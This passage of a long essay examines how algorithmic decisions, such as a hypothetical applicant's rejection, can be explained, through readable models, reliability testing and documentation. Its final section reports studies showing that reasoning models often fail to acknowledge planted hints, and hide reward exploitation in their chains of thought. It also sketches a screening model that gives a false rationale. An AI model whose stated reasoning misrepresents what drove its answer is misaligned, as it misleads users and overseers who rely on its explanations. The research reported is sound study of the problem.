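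Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* where the argument no longer applies. Even someone who knows a borrower's whole file can't be certain the borrower will repay, but chance plays little part in whether a photograph contains a chair. On problems of the second kind, a more complicated model can keep improving, and very complex networks dominate work on images and language. Rudin writes that the same networks "haven't made a dent" on many problems where chance matters more.

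For images, Rudin's earlier article recommended networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but still can't understand how it calculated that they were similar. Researchers are now trying to build readable models for text too, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

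Ana's network uses a table of 40 inputs, and whether she stays a year depends on many things that no form records, such as her health or a better offer. Rudin would therefore expect a readable model to do about as well as the network on this kind of problem.

### Recent evidence on the cost in accuracy

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tables of data, provided that the developer chooses the readable model carefully. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, came within 0.04 of XGBoost, a leading opaque method, on three datasets. On three others it was more than 0.4 behind, and at worst it scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974. But a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on that same dataset. A company that tried only logistic regression there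 would wrongly conclude that readable models did not work.

The paper's own model, a neural network built from features that people can try to interpret, scored at most 0.02 below XGBoost on six datasets and 0.064 below it on the seventh. Its developers call it fully interpretable, though it takes much more effort to follow than three rules.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best on it. The software firm would therefore have to try several methods before it could credibly say that only an opaque network was good enough. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train, but the extra computing time is a small burden compared with screening people with the wrong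 model for years.

Another approach is to make only the last step readable. The strongest recent models for tables are large networks that compare each new case with past examples. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, rebuilt the final layer of such networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes:

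score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is what happened to one person in the training data, and each w is that person's weight. On 55 datasets, accuracy was on par with the existing networks. If Ana's network worked this way, an engineer could see that her 41% came mainly from former employees who had been out of work for years, and might wonder why the network had grouped her with them. But the earlier layers, which determine who resembles whom, would still be opaque.

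### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can follow a model notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help.

Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula behind them. The simplest formula used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Other participants had a model with eight inputs. Any difference in people's answers must have come from the presentation, because nothing else differed.

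People who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they understood it. But they did not follow the model any more closely than people with the opaque eight-input version, even though most would have done better by copying it.

The experiments tested whether people would catch the model's errors by showing them a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, although hardly anyone would pay that much for them. In three of the four experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this kind of mistake less than people who could not. In the other experiment, participants estimated each flat's price before they saw the model, and there was no difference.

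Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures distracted people from the flat itself. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and those who were also shown the formula no longer did significantly worse than the others.

The participants were not estate agents, and the experiments covered only one kind of model and one kind of task. But the results are evidence against a common defence of readable models, that a recruiter or judge who can see the rules will spot a bad result. It may help more to warn the recruiter about unusual cases, or to ask for their judgement before showing them the score.

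The experiments also give some evidence for readable models. The researchers knew which flats the model would misprice because they could read its formula and see that it overvalued bathrooms. People who inspect a model before anyone uses it have time to look for such weaknesses, so reading the formula helps them much more than it helps someone hurrying through cases.

### The case for proving reliability instead

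Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than 50 years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few patients would want doctors to withhold these drugs until someone could explain how they work.

Plausible explanations, on the other hand, have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Researchers also had reasons to expect large doses of beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, to prevent lung cancer. In a trial that combined it with another form of the vitamin, people who took the supplements were more likely to get cancer and to die than those who did not.

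Supporters of the reliability view conclude that in medicine, where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful tests protect patients better than explanations do. Insisting on a readable model also harms patients if that model misses illnesses that an opaque one would have found.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue that after-the-fact methods are unlikely to create trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous validation is a more direct way to achieve those aims. The faithfulness results described earlier support their argument. Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in checking systems as a whole. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of Ghassemi's talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws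 and biases.

For this view to protect anyone, "reliable" has to mean more than a good score on the developer's own data. A serious programme of proof would include the following:

- Developers test the system on records from several hospitals and look for the conditions under which it fails.
- Researchers run a trial that compares it with current care and measures what happens to patients.
- Regulators approve it only for the tasks that researchers have tested, as they approve drugs for particular conditions.
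- Hospitals keep measuring its accuracy after they start using it, because patients and treatments change.

*RISED* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating high-stakes decision-support systems before deployment, with healthcare as its example. But not everyone in medicine accepts the reliability view. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit the criticisms of explainable AI and still defend it. The AMA, in its policy, asks for both explanations and data on safety and efficacy.

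The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a successful trial in one hospital is better evidence that a drug will work in the next hospital than that a model will. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance everywhere, but what a model does depends on how each hospital collects its data. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. Its accuracy could fall in a hospital with different equipment.

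### What asthma did to the pneumonia data

Both sides discuss an American research project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for low-risk patients.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. But a separate system, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the records, because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

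The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had thought of. If pregnant women had also received extra care, the networks might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

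In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a more powerful kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The log-odds are another way of writing a probability, b is a starting value, and each f is a curve a doctor can see on a graph. For example, one curve shows how risk changes with age, and another shows how it changes with temperature. The model also had ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer together.

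In an invented example, the contributions to a patient's score from everything except asthma add up to −1.4, which means a 20% risk of death. The model then subtracts 0.7 for asthma, and the total falls to −2.1, or 11%. If the hospital admits only patients above 15%, it sends this one home. A doctor who sees the graph for asthma can set that contribution to zero, which returns the risk to 20%, and the hospital admits the patient.

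Caruana and colleagues' readable model lost little or no accuracy. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. This was 0.857 for the readable model with pairs of variables, 0.843 for logistic regression, and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model came close to them too.

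It also revealed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared protective, probably for the same reason as asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk to the American scientific society AAAS, reports that the 1990s team had not known about chest pain and heart disease because its rule-based system had not learned rules about them, though the neural networks probably had. Reading a simple model can therefore miss faults in a more powerful one, which is a reason to read the model that will make the predictions.

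Models also get harder to read as they grow. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, while a second model in the same paper, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000. A doctor could examine the terms that mattered most for one patient, but would be unlikely to read them all.

### Whether testing would have found the problem

The usual way to test a model is to hold back some records during training and then see how well the model predicts their outcomes. Caruana and colleagues did this with 4,352 of their patients. Such a test could not have exposed the asthma problem, because the asthmatic patients held back had also received intensive care and tended to survive. The dangerous pattern would even have raised the model's score, because it made the predictions more accurate.

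| Check | Would it reveal the asthma problem? |
|---|---|
| Test on patients held back from the same records | No, because they received the same extra care |
| Test on records from another hospital | Probably not, if that hospital also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care |
| Trial in which the model helps decide who goes home | Possibly, but only after patients had come to harm |
| Doctors reading the model | Yes, if they know that asthma is dangerous |
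| Asking what treatment lay behind the recorded outcomes | Yes, as a general problem, though not which patients it affects most |

A trial would come closest to the real conditions of use, but it could easily miss the problem. If it sent 50 asthmatic patients home and this doubled their risk of death from 5% to 10%, the expected number of deaths would rise from 2.5 to 5, a difference so small that chance could well produce it. The researchers would also have to think of counting asthmatic patients separately. And no hospital could ethically withhold care from such patients just to collect better data, as Caruana (2017) points out in his slides.

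Defenders of the reliability view reply that the project used data unsuited to its purpose. The records showed which patients died given the care they received, but hospitals needed to know who would die without that care, and no test had shown that the model could predict this. Proper validation would have limited the model to predicting deaths under the usual care. Caruana accepts part of this, describing the original model in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) as correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under normal care, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

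This reply also shows that fixing the asthma term might not be enough. Every patient's outcome reflects treatment, and doctors treat people who look very ill more intensively. The same distortion could therefore affect the terms for blood pressure or breathing rate. Doctors caught the asthma pattern because they already knew it was wrong, but they would probably miss an error that looked reasonable.

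Still, it's easier to know the right question in hindsight. The project's researchers were experts working with doctors, and by Caruana and colleagues' account, a readable rule alerted them to the problem. The case supports reading a model before use even when its test results are excellent, especially if people's past decisions influenced the outcomes in the data, but it isn't a reason to skip the trial afterwards.

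Hiring data have a similar gap. The software firm knows how long past employees stayed, but not whether the people the chain rejected would have stayed. The chain could find out by hiring a random sample of suitable applicants who scored below 60% and seeing how many were still there after a year. Unlike sending asthmatic patients home, this would put nobody's life at risk. If the firm then compared applicants who had a current job with those who did not, it would probably find that the network badly underrated the first group. An ordinary test on past employees' complete files could not have shown this.

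### Whether a test result helps someone who was refused

Suppose the chain runs such a trial, corrects the error it finds, and can prove that its network judges 85% of applicants correctly. It still refuses some people by mistake. If it tells a rejected applicant this figure, she can't tell from it whether she is among the other 15%. She could ask whether the trial included people like her, but she has no fact about herself to dispute.

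This matters less in medicine. A patient and her doctor usually both want the right diagnosis, so a more accurate test helps the patient even if nobody can explain it. She can also ask for a second test or decline the treatment. Ana and the supermarket chain don't share an aim like this. The chain can fill its vacancies while wrongly rejecting many good applicants, so an average success rate that satisfies the chain may do little for those applicants. The reliability argument is therefore much stronger for a cancer scan than for a job, a loan or bail.

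Proof of accuracy also does not answer the argument from power, which is that good results are not enough to make power over others legitimate. It would not satisfy the GDPR either, because CK was entitled to know how the rating firm had used her data.

A readable model makes it easier for people to check and contest predictions about them. If a court used Angelino and colleagues' list, a man of 30 could see that it predicted his arrest because he had more than three prior offences. If one of the four on his record belonged to someone else, he could show that the prediction should have been different. Rudin describes a similar arrangement for loans. The model may contain hundreds of rules, but each refused applicant needs to see only the one that applied. A lender might tell an applicant that it refused her because of a recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts, and she could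 check both facts without reading the rest of the model.

Such a rule can still be unfair, and neither the defendant nor the borrower can tell whether it predicts anything just by reading it. They would need the test results. An organisation that can find a readable model as accurate as an opaque one therefore has good reason to use it, and to test it in the conditions where it will make decisions. If only an opaque model is accurate enough, as may be true for reading some medical scans, the organisation needs the stronger proof required under the reliability view, and should still let people check the data it holds about them.

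A readable model would help Ana only if someone showed her the result. If she had seen a rule that deducted 25 points for a three-year employment gap, she would have spotted the mistake in seconds, but the chain could use that rule for years without telling any applicant.

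## The view that documentation and disclosure meet the duty

Supporters of documentation argue that outsiders can judge a system from records of its purpose, data, tests, limits and past failures, even when nobody can follow its calculation. If someone had written a note on how the software firm's program handled blank dates, a reader could have found the mistake that lost Ana her interview without understanding the network.

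Shareholders judge companies in a similar way. They read the annual accounts rather than every invoice, and they can rely on the accounts because these follow a common format and an outside auditor has checked them. Documentation also works for any model, including those with no readable alternative. It can cover the choices people made in building a model, which Selbst and Barocas wanted critics to examine and which no analysis of a network would reveal.

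### Data sheets, model cards and system cards

Two of the best-known formats date from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *data sheet*, modelled on the sheets manufacturers supply with electronic components. It records why people collected a dataset, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short summary of a trained model. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a model card covers the model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations.

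A *system card* covers the model together with the product around it, including filters, other software and human checks. AI companies now often publish one when they release a major language model. In Ana's case, the records might have contained the following:

| Record | Entry that would have mattered to Ana |
|---|---|
| Data sheet | The program treats a job with no end date as ending on the day it began |
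| Model card | The firm tested the network only on complete files of past employees |
| System card | The chain rejects everyone below 60% before a recruiter reads the form |
| Incident log | Another employer has complained about low scores for people who have jobs |

Anyone at the supermarket chain who read the entry about end dates could have spotted the error. But people can document only what they know and think worth writing down. Nobody at the firm realised the date rule was harming anyone, so a hurried engineer might have written only "we standardised all dates". A good template reduces this risk, because an engineer who has to fill in a box on missing values must first find out how the program treats them.

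### ABOUT ML

In 2019, the year it began its interview study of explanations, the Partnership on AI also launched a documentation project called ABOUT ML (Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles). It aimed to collect existing ways of documenting AI systems, find out which ones work, and make those normal practice across the industry.

The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* suggests headings for such records. For a dataset, they include the reasons for collecting it, how people processed it, and the "types and sources of judgement calls" they made. Treating a blank date as the end of a job is one such call. For a model, the headings include its specification, training, evaluation and maintenance.

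The Partnership recommends that companies write a detailed version of their documentation for their own staff and a less sensitive one for the public. The internal version can help engineers find faults even if the company publishes nothing. Outsiders, however, depend on what the company chooses to publish.

ABOUT ML defines transparency broadly, as all "efforts to increase explainability, interpretability or other acts of communication and disclosure". Publishing a model card and building an understandable model both count as transparency, so a company asked for an understandable model can offer a model card instead.

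The Partnership admitted that there was no consensus on which forms of documentation work best, or on what companies need to disclose for each purpose. It therefore offered common themes rather than "a rigid list of requirements", which was reasonable for a new field but meant that no company could fail to comply.

### What 13 providers report about the effects of their models

The Partnership later examined what happens after a company releases a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that can serve as the basis for many products. In the Partnership's 2025 report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya found that providers collected some information about their models' effects but generally did not share it.

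They identified several obstacles. With no agreed division of responsibility, each organisation could say that another was responsible. A company that builds a model may not see how people use it, because the makers of individual apps hold that data. Publishing evidence of harm can also expose a company to lawsuits. And when anyone can download a model and run it privately, its developer has little way of knowing how people use it.

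The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* followed in April 2026. It assessed 13 providers, which Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They divided four practices into 19 activities and rated the progress of the leading companies and of everyone else:

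| Practice | Leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Support and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and breaches of usage policies | Moderate | Limited |
| Share feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

(The Partnership's summary gives both ratings for the rest of the field on usage.)

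Disclosure has improved most on the information least likely to embarrass a company. The public now knows more than ever about what people use AI models for and how the models might affect jobs, but it still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but outsiders cannot tell how widespread most other kinds of misuse are.

Incident reports are the most useful of the four for people in Ana's position. One rejected applicant cannot tell a fault from bad luck, but a public record of similar complaints against several employers would reveal a pattern.

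The Partnership also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to recipients privately. Lazar accepts that organisations can sometimes explain their systems in private to the public's representatives. But journalists, independent researchers and rejected applicants learn nothing from a private report, and have to trust that whoever received it acted on it.

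At least five of the 13 providers are members of the Partnership, which gets about half its revenue from companies. That is a reason to compare its findings with those of researchers who score each company by name.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a team of academic researchers has scored large AI developers on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and consequences. A company gets one point for each item it discloses in enough detail.

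Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above the 37 of 2023. The 13 companies fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
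| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The fall since 2024 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Under the old criteria, for example, a company could get credit for describing its model's capabilities only as "text generation". The researchers also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), whose scores averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

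Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%.

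The spread between companies is more informative than the average. IBM scored 95 overall and got all 34 points for the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral got none of those points. Midjourney and xAI had the lowest totals, at 14 each. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly depends on how much a company cares about it. That is probably right, but some companies also have more to lose by disclosing. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that some developers treat their computing resources as a competitive secret. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, put the total cost of its model at only about $10 million, so it may have had less to protect.

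Making a model's weights public does not make its developer transparent either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of the models that the index assessed, but the companies' scores averaged only 30.

### Whether outsiders can rely on what companies publish

Records can replace an understanding of the system only if they give outsiders enough to check the company's claims. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published tests of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers.

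Companies disclosed less about risks, and only four published the results of risk tests when they released their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. Companies have a commercial reason to publish impressive test results, but a frank account of risks may help someone sue them.

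Outside researchers can do some of this work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that independent groups cover bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers do. But only developers can give an authoritative account of where their data came from or what training cost. The paper's interviews found that companies give such disclosures low priority unless they need them for sales or regulatory compliance. This weakens the case for leaving documentation to voluntary commitments.

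The index is also a limited guide to any duty to explain because it gives points for disclosure, not good conduct. A company could get full marks by thoroughly describing a harmful model, and none of the 100 questions covers whether a company can explain why its model produced a particular output.

### What the law requires developers to publish

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. They must:

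- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content on which they trained the model.

Much of this information therefore goes to regulators and business customers. The main document the public sees is the summary of training content, which companies must write using a template from the European Commission. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

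Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, including the one for the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. As of March 2026, they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Small teams had written good summaries, so the large companies could hardly argue that the task was too difficult. But the Commission could not fine companies over the summaries until August 2026, so they had little reason to hurry.

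California and New York focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

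The public may learn a lot from these laws about how a large laboratory handles dangerous capabilities. They would not help Ana, because the firm that built her network is far too small for them to apply and a wrongly rejected application is not a catastrophe.

### Documents that are true but useless

A company can publish accurate information that hardly anyone can use. Early in 2026, the Partnership on AI arranged a session between its committee of business users of AI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, which was drafting guidance on documentation. According to the Partnership's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026), one conclusion was that policymakers, business staff and the public must be able to read the documents. Otherwise transparency becomes "performative", because companies have technically disclosed the information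 but readers cannot interpret it. Suggestions included plain-language examples and model templates.

The session also considered how much detail a standard should prescribe. A hospital and a film studio need to document different things, but if every company invents its own format, nobody can compare the results. NIST proposes a common template with "profiles" that adapt it to particular industries. A profile for recruitment could, for instance, require firms to state how their programs handle missing dates.

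The UK's data protection regulator found similar problems when it examined leading developers of generative AI. The National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that the developers' privacy information was often too technical and hard to find. Many also did not know well enough whether their training data contained personal data, so clearer writing alone would not let them disclose it properly.

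Other weaknesses concern what the documents cover:

- *Missing sections.* *MetaGAI* cites an analysis of a large number of model cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often absent or incomplete. These are the sections a critic would need most.
- *Scattered and outdated information.* *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes documentation spread over research papers, code repositories and blog posts, which developers often fail to update when they change a model.
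- *Too narrow a focus.* Most system cards describe mainly the model and leave out the software around it, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). Few serve as a running log of failures and repairs.

In Ana's case, the mistake was in the program that prepared the data, so a system card that described only the network could have been long, honest and well written without mentioning it.

### Different documents for different readers

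Defenders of disclosure can reply that critics expect too much from a single document. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first decide who will read a report and what decision it should inform. Investors want to know where to invest, governments need evidence for policy, and safety researchers want technical results that would mean little to the other two groups. Wallace works for the Partnership and Allison-Hope advises it, and their article draws on its latest project.

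That project is the Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July to help companies report on AI to investors and others. It covers four areas:

1. how the board and managers oversee AI
2. how AI affects the company's strategy, and how that strategy affects people and the environment
3. how the company identifies and manages these effects and risks
4. what it measures and what targets it has set.

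The draft advises companies to disclose only *material* information, which is information that could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. This is sensible, because readers can miss what matters in a long report. For example, the software firm might disclose what share of its revenue comes from high-risk uses, which in the draft include employment decisions, and describe how people can complain and get a remedy. An investor could then ask what would happen to the firm if thousands of wrongly rejected applicants sued.

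But materiality depends on the reader. A mistaken refusal that matters greatly to Ana doesn't matter to a shareholder. The draft recognises that information can also be material because of its effects on people and society, but even a report on that basis would describe applicants in general.

In an annex, the Partnership matches eight types of report to six audiences. Model and system cards are mainly for regulators, insurers, safety researchers, and business customers and developers. The other two audiences are investors and a group called "stakeholders", such as civil society and labour. People who have been refused a job or a loan are not listed separately.

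Organisations can still use the documents on applicants' behalf. If the model card showed that the firm had tested the network only on complete files, a trade union could ask the chain what happens to incomplete ones. Most applicants lack the time and the expertise to do this, so they may benefit more from a document that a union reads than from one addressed to them. The reply therefore answers the complaint that ordinary people can't read a technical report. But if every audience needs information suited to its own decisions, someone deciding whether to contest a refusal needs information about that refusal, and none of the eight types of report contains it.

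### How much of the 2016 wording documentation can satisfy

Even perfect documents would describe only how the network treats applicants in general. Ana might learn that it is less reliable for people with incomplete records, but not that her own record was incomplete. If the firm stored the inputs behind every score, someone would still have to look up her entry and send it to her. That is why the individual rights in European law require more than publication.

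Well-written documents can almost entirely satisfy the Partnership's seventh tenet if it is read narrowly, as a call for public education about AI. They can also make particular systems more "understandable", since people can learn from them what a system is for, what data went into it and how often it fails.

Documentation and disclosure cannot make a system "interpretable", because a complex network is just as hard to follow after its developer has published a model card. Horvitz's doctor also asked about one particular patient, and a model card would not have contained the answer.

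Documentation serves some of the reasons for a duty to explain better than others. It can supply the audit trail that Lazar wants for accountability. It also helps engineers and auditors look for faults if it covers the whole system. It helps least when a person wants to contest a decision, and a company that has published excellent documentation may still owe that person an explanation.

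## Whether large language models can be explained

The software firm could at least list the 40 inputs to Ana's network and change them one at a time. An employer can now screen applications with a large language model instead, which has no short list of inputs.

Suppose the supermarket makes this switch. A recruiter pastes in Ana's whole application, the job description and any notes on file, and the model writes a recommendation. It receives the text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. An application might contain 2,000 of them, and the effect of each depends on the others. "Left" means something different in "I left in March" than in "the staff left in my charge". Feature attribution could still give every token a share of the responsibility, but Ana would learn almost nothing from seeing a small share for "left". The output is also harder to explain, because the old network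 produced one score, while a language model produces a paragraph, one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it.

A language model can also answer questions about itself. If the recruiter asks why it recommended rejecting Ana, it will reply in seconds with one or two causes in everyday words, which is what Miller found people expect. But it writes this reply the same way it writes any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reply describes the calculation behind the recommendation.

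The model would probably not repeat the mistake about Ana's blank end date, since people often leave the date blank for a current job, but it could make others. Suppose someone has accidentally put a note about another applicant, "area manager not keen", in Ana's file. The model might follow the note but write that she lacks supervisory experience. The recruiter would find this plausible, and Ana would waste her appeal arguing about her experience.

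### Reasoning that a model writes before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. Companies train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it because this improves the models' answers to hard questions. If the text faithfully described how the model reached its answer, it would be an unusually good explanation, in plain language and available for every decision.

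Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested this by planting hints in multiple-choice exam questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later used the same design on other models:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, assume that the hint influenced it.
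4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic's study used six types of hint, such as an expert's opinion or a leaked answer key. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

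The design has limits. Researchers planted the hints, so they knew what to look for, but a recruiter doesn't know which sentence in a file changed the model's answer. A model that was unsure of its answer may sometimes have changed it for a reason other than the hint. The test also covers only one influence on the answer, so it doesn't show whether the chain of thought describes the others accurately.

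### Tests of newer models in 2026

Young tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting one type of hint that only reordered the options. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do reliably better. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

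| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning thus mentioned rule-breaking more often than social pressure. This is a problem for hiring, where the most likely improper influences are a manager's opinion or an earlier rejection.

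These rates are not comparable with the much lower ones from 2025. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8% between the two studies. Young suggests this is because the new study used more explicit hints and counted acknowledgements more generously, and because the company may have updated the model. Even within the new study, the rate for the professor's opinion depended on the counting method. The main method counted only reasoning that relied on the professor's view and gave 53.9%, while a second method accepted almost any mention of the professor and gave 97.3%. A model can mention an opinion, appear to set it aside, and then reach the same answer by an argument it would not otherwise have made.

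Readers of the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. If the supermarket's recruiter saw only the recommendation, they would probably see no mention of the note in Ana's file, even if the model had written about it in its chain of thought.

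*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For instance, it may answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

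### Whether the written steps do any work

Another test checks whether the answer depends on the written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 leading models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". But in o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason, between 74% and 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, 24% were necessary.

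An unnecessary step in a model's reasoning can still be correct. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can correctly show why, but their working justifies the answer rather than causing it. The same applies to a model's unnecessary steps.

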